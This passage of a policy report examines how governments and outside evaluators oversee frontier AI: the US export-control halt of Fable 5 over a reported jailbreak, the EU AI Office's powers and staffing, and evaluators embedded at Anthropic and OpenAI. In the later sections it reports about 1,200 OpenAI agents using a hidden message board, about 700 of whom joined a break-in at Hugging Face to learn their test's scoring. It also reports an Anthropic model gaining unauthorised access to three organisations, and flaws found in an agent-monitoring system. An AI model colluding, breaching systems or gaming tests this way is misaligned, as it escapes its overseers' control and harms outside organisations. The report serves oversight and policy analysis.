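Lutnick had signed an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even a foreign employee in its US offices. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

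Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two legal grounds for the letter. Congress has given the department power over emerging technologies essential to national security. Export rules also let BIS require a licence if goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had not previously claimed that access to an AI model counts as an export, and it never published the letter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

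### Conflicting accounts

Much of the evidence about that week comes from anonymous sources. In *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a *Washington Post* report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, two White House officials said that their trust in Anthropic had broken down earlier, over access to Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted export controls, while others in the administration advised against them as too drastic.

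The main on-the-record source for the administration's account is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI czar and by then co-chaired his council of technology advisers. His account appears in the Tom's Hardware article *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

| Disputed point | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| When controls first came up | Weeks earlier, over the access list (unnamed officials) | First threatened on 12 June (unnamed person close to the company) |
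| Names of the extra organisations | Anthropic took days to supply them (unnamed officials) | It did not withhold the name of a partner (unnamed person close to the company) |
| Reaching Amodei on 12 June | He was at a "wellness retreat" (unnamed officials) | "Absolutely false" (spokesperson) |
| Response to the flaw | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Sacks) | The flaw was narrow, and other models could do the same things (company statement) |
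| Urgency | Technical staff reached Washington only on Sunday night (unnamed official) | Senior technical staff met officials online all weekend (spokesperson) |

An unnamed senior official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, also blamed the company's conduct more than the flaw. If these officials are right, the decision depended largely on whether they could trust Anthropic. The testing centre could have told them how serious the flaw was, but it had no special knowledge of the company's reliability.

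### What the centre had tested

Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

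Kessler implied that they mattered more. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was the testing centre's job. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

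Kessler's testimony does not establish that anyone at the centre had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter. The centre had little time to do so, because Amazon's warning reached the White House on Thursday and the order went out on Friday. Officials may have relied on an earlier evaluation of the model's general hacking ability.

The important technical question was whether Amazon's method gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, switching Fable off did almost nothing to stop attackers from using the abilities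 described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But government testers could have checked it fairly quickly by giving the same code to the older models, and the centre had people who knew how. They may well have done so, but the public cannot tell, because officials had told the centre that same month to stop publishing its reviews. The public learned the testers' view from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

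More than 100 security experts and technology executives asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls, according to The Decoder. They argued that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told the *Post*, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." The signatories wanted the industry to use security research to improve products, not to ban them. Researchers may decide not to submit a report if they expect it to result in all users losing access to the product.

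The government's best argument is that it had to decide before the evidence was complete. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and a few weeks without it would do much less harm than a successful attack on a power grid. That would justify a pause of several days while the centre reproduced Amazon's result. The argument is weaker for a halt that continued after the testers had had time to examine the evidence.

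### Eighteen days

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted US organisations use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In late July Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions.

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocks more harmless programming requests. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on future model releases. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI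 models* quotes Lutnick saying that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although no statute requires the government to approve an AI model.

OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

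Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. In the terms of the deterrence formula, companies now have reason to think the government is more likely to act on a problem. But the government has never said how serious a flaw must be before it acts. Companies therefore have a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, which will not necessarily make their models safer.

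Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first factor.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes that the testing centre and the NSA evaluate jailbreaks (CNAS 2026). They would reproduce each reported technique, try it on models from across the industry and assess how serious it was. One advantage is that developers would not assess their own failures. Had this system been in place, Lutnick would also have had an expert opinion to consult before he signed anything.

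### Directors, publications and reporting lines

The centre was in a weak position to insist on being heard in June. In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into his job. Burns was a respected researcher, but officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. The UK has not ruled out hiring from the industry. Concern about such hiring is reasonable, but a government that rules it out will find few other people who know how frontier models work.

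Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns in April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The June executive order divided responsibility for testing among several national security bodies, including the NSA, and did not give the centre the main role, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that Cairncross and other officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work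 that the centre was already doing.

The pause was only partial at first. In July, the centre's evaluators judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. By August, members of Congress were asking why reports had stopped.

It is hard to tell how much useful work the centre still does in private. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The US testers may have found fewer, or they may have reported theirs confidentially. OpenAI credited both bodies with helping to improve its products in 2025.

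In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Reuters' summary, carried by CNA, attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

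### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump has since turned to voluntary promises and a group of officials who already run other agencies. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to try to prevent their systems from hacking others and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

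The accord sets no penalties or deadlines, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. It may still have some legal effect. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter think such voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

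| Leader | Current post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer; chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Senior executive at Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

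They know a good deal about law, business and investment, but none of them made a career of building or testing AI models. They could gain interactional expertise by talking regularly with people who have, and specialists from the testing centre would be well placed to teach them. That is one good reason to bring some of the centre's staff closer to the White House.

Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority or budget. It cannot itself give companies orders, but its leaders have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when Trump appointed him to help coordinate relations with AI companies. The Commerce Department can issue another export-control letter. In November the Justice Department created a unit to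 support Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Without a statute, the Force also has no fixed remit and no duty to explain its decisions. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Michael has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

Kupor has described a more regular form of oversight. In an October interview reported by MeriTalk, he said that outside auditors might report to companies' boards while the government kept the power to check compliance and enforce it. He did not want the government to rely on companies' word that they had done the work. He opposed a broad slowdown in AI development, arguing that rival countries would continue.

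### Political control and the right to be wrong

Some critics of these changes told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress test results to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected to putting an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official in charge. He said this treats AI safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and would leave less attention for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

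Others argued that working closer to Trump could bring the centre influence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this view some support, since the centre was then formally separate from the White House and senior officials apparently took little notice of it. The UK institute shows that a testing body can be close to ministers and still publish much of its work.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call interventions like the June order "presidential regulation". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) summarises Meyer and Sitaraman's objection that such regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. The Cato Institute usually wants less regulation than Meyer and Sitaraman do, but it also objects to the June order. It warns that a president could remove a model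 from the market because he disliked its political slant, without publishing his reasons or meeting any fixed standard. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

Feaver's principle that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, because voters can remove them, supports the other side. The centre's staff can estimate how much a jailbreak would help a hacker, but they have no special claim to decide whether a useful product is worth that risk, or how to respond when a company gives sensitive technology to a foreign firm that officials distrust. If Trump's officials had listened to the centre and then halted Fable anyway, they would have been entitled to do so.

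This argument works, though, only if leaders hear from the specialists before they decide, and voters can find out what the leaders decided and why. It is doubtful that Trump's officials asked the centre about Amazon's finding before they acted. Lutnick's letter and the centre's evaluations remained unpublished, so voters had little chance to judge the decision. There is also no public evidence that anyone overruled the centre, because nobody has published what it advised.

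The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from court review for arbitrariness, so the courts offer less protection than they do against most regulators, though constitutional challenges remain possible. Lutnick therefore had something close to the right to be wrong that a president has when giving military orders, but he used it against a private company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts", and said the June order did not meet that standard.

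### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre and its present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the ceiling set by House appropriators. The House Science Committee considered and amended the bill in the last week of June. According to Transformer, some members wanted more funding, but a procedural rule stopped them from formally proposing it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expected the money to let the centre do much the same work "a little bit better". A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since specialists would have more reason to expect lasting jobs.

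The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private auditors. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which nearly ended its chances of passing. Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass parts of it separately.

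Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the bill would let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. They also report that critics doubted whether the government could ever meet the bill's conditions for blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

By early December Congress had not passed legislation to establish the centre in law or give it the larger budget. Bills that have not passed will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities meets. According to Transformer, neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the Great American AI Act would let the centre itself stop a release, so its specialists would still depend on other officials to act on their findings.

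## The European AI Office: legal powers and the staff to use them

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand a frontier model for testing, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine its developer. Neither the US testing centre nor the UK's institute, which tests models only with developers' agreement, has these powers. The Commission acts through its AI Office in Brussels. The office's unit that examines the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

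### What the AI Act allows

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm from things like biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control over a model.

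Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

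The Act calls these demands "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, around 200 times the penalty that the FAA proposed for Boeing's quality violations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when evaluating a model, ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers tried. This access is probably enough for the retraining method that UK researchers used to expose hidden abilities.

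The Office can see less of how a company works from day to day. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission could interview companies' staff during investigations. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* mentions powers to conduct interviews and inspect premises only for certain AI systems, the products that companies build on models, and not for the models themselves. The Office therefore has no equivalent of the examiners stationed inside banks. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report violations to it anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on another firm's model can also file complaints about that firm.

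### Recruiting the staff

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press reports a few weeks later put the unit at 36 or 37 people, perhaps because they left out some categories of staff. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

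The number of companies and models these people cover is less certain. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Some signatories do not make models advanced enough to carry the systemic-risk duties. If, for example, ten developers made such models and each released four a year, the safety unit would have 40 releases a year to examine, slightly more than one per member of staff, as well as incidents and models already on sale. The UK's institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical specialists.

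Transformer found that the Office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. That is good pay by most employers' standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The UK's institute can pay above normal civil-service rates, whereas EU pay scales are rigid. Hiring also takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. At least two people left the Office for the UK's institute in 2025.

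Nationality rules further shrink the pool of candidates. Commission staff normally have to be EU citizens, and managers feel pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), a vacancy notice for the compliance unit, refers to a list of under-represented member states. EU institutions can employ foreigners under certain conditions, but doing so is politically difficult. Fiona Scott Morton, a US economist, gave up a senior Commission post in competition policy after French President Emmanuel Macron and others objected to her nationality (Euronews, 2025).

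The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official who had worked on telecommunications policy and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico report. He can learn enough to question specialists, as Franklin Miller did, but Miller had years to do so, and the nuclear war plan changed more slowly than AI models do.

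The Office also wanted a lead scientific adviser to guide its testing of models. The job had a basic salary of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, and applications closed in December 2024, according to regimpact. More than 19 months later, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

The Commission expects to offer about 40 more jobs across the two units during 2027. Its call for applicants (European Commission, 2026) covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will be able to test a model. They will be contract agents rather than permanent officials, so the Office may lose some of them just as they get to know the companies.

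### The scientific panel and outside evaluators

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of whom work at universities, for renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, but members do not have to be EU citizens, and 13 are from outside the EU. These include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The Office would struggle to hire people like them as staff.

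Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert must give facts and reasons and have the support of at least a simple majority of members, according to Springlex (2025), which reproduces the panel's rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. If the panel lacks facts, it can ask the Commission to request them from a provider. The panel cannot make the Commission act on an alert, so its warnings could go unheeded, as Kistiakowsky's did.

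The Commission's list of panel members, updated in November, still included Abate. If he still sits on the panel, he can vote on whether it alerts the Office, which he also advises. One vote in 60 matters little, but the panel's value depends partly on its independence from the officials it advises.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them directly from the panel, select them after an open call (which it can use to build a standing list), or hire them through ordinary procurement. It must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence, but such contracts do not automatically disqualify them. Developers are among the most experienced testers' main customers, so a strict Commission may rule those testers out, while a lenient one may hire people who hope for the developer's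 next contract. Either way, unlike Boeing's authorised representatives, the evaluators do not work for the company whose product they judge.

### From an alert to a decision

Suppose panel members suspect that a new model can break out of the closed environments in which its developer tests it. The table shows the steps that could lead from their alert to a fine. The AI Board mentioned there consists of representatives of the member states.

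| Step | What happens | What the Office has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The panel votes for an alert, and the Office informs the AI Board | Whether the danger is plausible enough to pursue |
| Information request | The developer has to answer by a deadline | Whether the answers are complete and the developer's own tests were sound |
| Access | After the Office consults the Board, the Commission specifies the tools and components it needs | What kind of access would reveal the danger |
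| Evaluation | Staff or outside experts test the model | Whether the results are reliable, and whether the model recognised the test |
| Measures | The Commission requests safeguards or a withdrawal, or makes the developer's own commitments binding | Whether the concern is "serious and substantiated", and whether the proposed safeguards would work |
| Preliminary findings | The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes of evidence | Whether the developer's technical objections are right |
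| Fine | The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine | How to defend the technical findings to judges |

Outside experts can carry out the tests and advise on everything else, but the Office has to make a technical judgment at every step. If an official asks for the wrong kind of access, the tests may miss a model's dangers. When the engineers who built the model send a 50-page reply, an official needs at least interactional expertise to tell which of their objections matter.

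The whole sequence could take longer than a model stays current. The rules guarantee the developer time to reply but set no overall deadline for the Commission, which has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs both an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous model might supply some of that evidence, because developers of the most advanced models have a legal duty to reduce systemic risks. The Office would still have to recognise the danger within days.

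### The first requests for information

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm represents providers. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act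 Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some developers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about AI systems. But Article 91 requires model providers to supply the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine them if they do not.

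In October Virkkunen spoke publicly about the security requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Reuters reported that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July (Foo, 2026). The Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and used its new power to ask for more.

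Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably partly because the models broke out during testing, while much of the Act concerns models that companies have put on the EU market. A narrow reading would leave the Office unable to act on some of the clearest evidence of loss of control so far.

The Commission had less leverage before August. According to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*, a spokesman said in May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to the company's models. OpenAI had offered access to one of its own. IAPP quoted the spokesman as promising that from August the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Anthropic's Mythos.

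There is no public sign that the Commission has used that power. In September it was still building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German summary of a report by the technology site Heise. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that help build their successors. As far as public reports show, by early December the Office had requested information but had not evaluated a model, ordered a withdrawal or imposed a fine.

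### Too slow or too heavy-handed

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase the team from 36 officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The AI researcher Théophile Touzet thinks the work will probably take more than 150 people. Even if all 40 new posts went to the safety unit, it would have only about 76 staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 staff between them.

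The Commission responds by pointing to its recruitment plans, the panel and the requests it has already sent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has said enforcement will continue. A spokesman said in September that it was high time for companies to get their most advanced models under control. But more staff will not make up for a lack of political will. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. If developers expect the EU to back down under US pressure, a possible fine of €600 million will not deter them much.

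Many companies think the EU already asks too much. Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but they have since pressed for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

The Commission replies that the code is voluntary and companies can comply in other ways. Virkkunen also argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. Four months of questionnaires are hardly heavy-handed, and Mätzler, whose clients are providers, called the Office's approach before August "very cooperative". Companies have more reason to worry about what the Office may do next. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system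 until its owner can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. A small team could impose such an order by mistake if it misread a test, so developers also benefit if the Office hires people who understand their models.

A small staff also has to choose what to examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, warned the Commission against focusing all its enforcement on cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. The requests to more than 30 companies about training data suggest it has not done so, but officials can't test models while they are checking copyright summaries.

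Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September that the EU would work with partners such as Canada and the UK to evaluate models, according to Mondaq. That may be the quickest way to get more skilled testers, since the UK's institute already employs them and the Commission can compel a company to provide the model. The Commission and the institute would have to agree on who may see a developer's secrets, because EU law requires the Commission and any experts it appoints to keep them confidential.

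## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They are embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with working access inside an AI company. They probably see more of how a frontier developer works than any government official does, but no law requires Anthropic to host them, and it can end the arrangement. OpenAI began a more restricted version with four organisations in November.

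### Two promises in September

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei called this arrangement the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, presumably because no company will hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. He committed Anthropic to it whether or not others followed. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

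Both companies were under pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic researcher resigned with dire warnings about where the technology was heading. CNA reported that they were also presenting outside evaluators as a safeguard that would not slow development. Later in September both signed the White House accord, which mentions independent evaluation but does not describe how it should work.

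Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a more principled reason. The company wants to account to the public for its decisions, but some of the evidence behind them could help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read that evidence in private and publish a reasoned conclusion about the risk. As long as readers trust the evaluator, this narrows the gap between what the company knows and what the public knows without full disclosure.

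### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had already tried something similar after the Hugging Face attack, when it let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine its internal records. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

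OpenAI disclosed the attack before the investigators finished, so the investigators did not uncover it. But they gave the public an account of its scale and purpose that did not rest only on the company's word. The Australian government had no such account when it learned of the Medicare breach.

The work was hurried. OpenAI first allowed two days on site, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The investigation took six days over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. To read every message and file themselves in those six days, the three investigators would each have had to get through nearly 3,900 a day.

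They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The broad findings probably do not depend on any one of these analyses, but the investigators could easily have missed things.

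OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it. They said that no other information important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that, when writing and redacting the report, they were influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Examiners at the New York Fed also worried about upsetting bankers, although they had a legal right to the banks' files.

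In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood were not free to disclose any redactions.

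### Anthropic's terms

In September both companies said that evaluators should decide what to publish. But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and the two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work.

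Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said it only redacted confidential information. One person said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

Anthropic announced its terms a week later. METR's team has roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what was removed. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

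METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is also working with Anthropic on evaluations.

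CNA lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as off limits to METR. But an earlier CNA report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says METR may have to leave them out of what it publishes. That arrangement would allow much better assessments, because evaluators could use what they read about a model's architecture in their judgments even if they couldn't describe it.

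METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. On 5 November it published an assessment, based on much deeper access, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

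METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than the "narrowly defined" redactions it had announced in October would require. METR had been working on the assessment for months, so the difference may come from terms set earlier.

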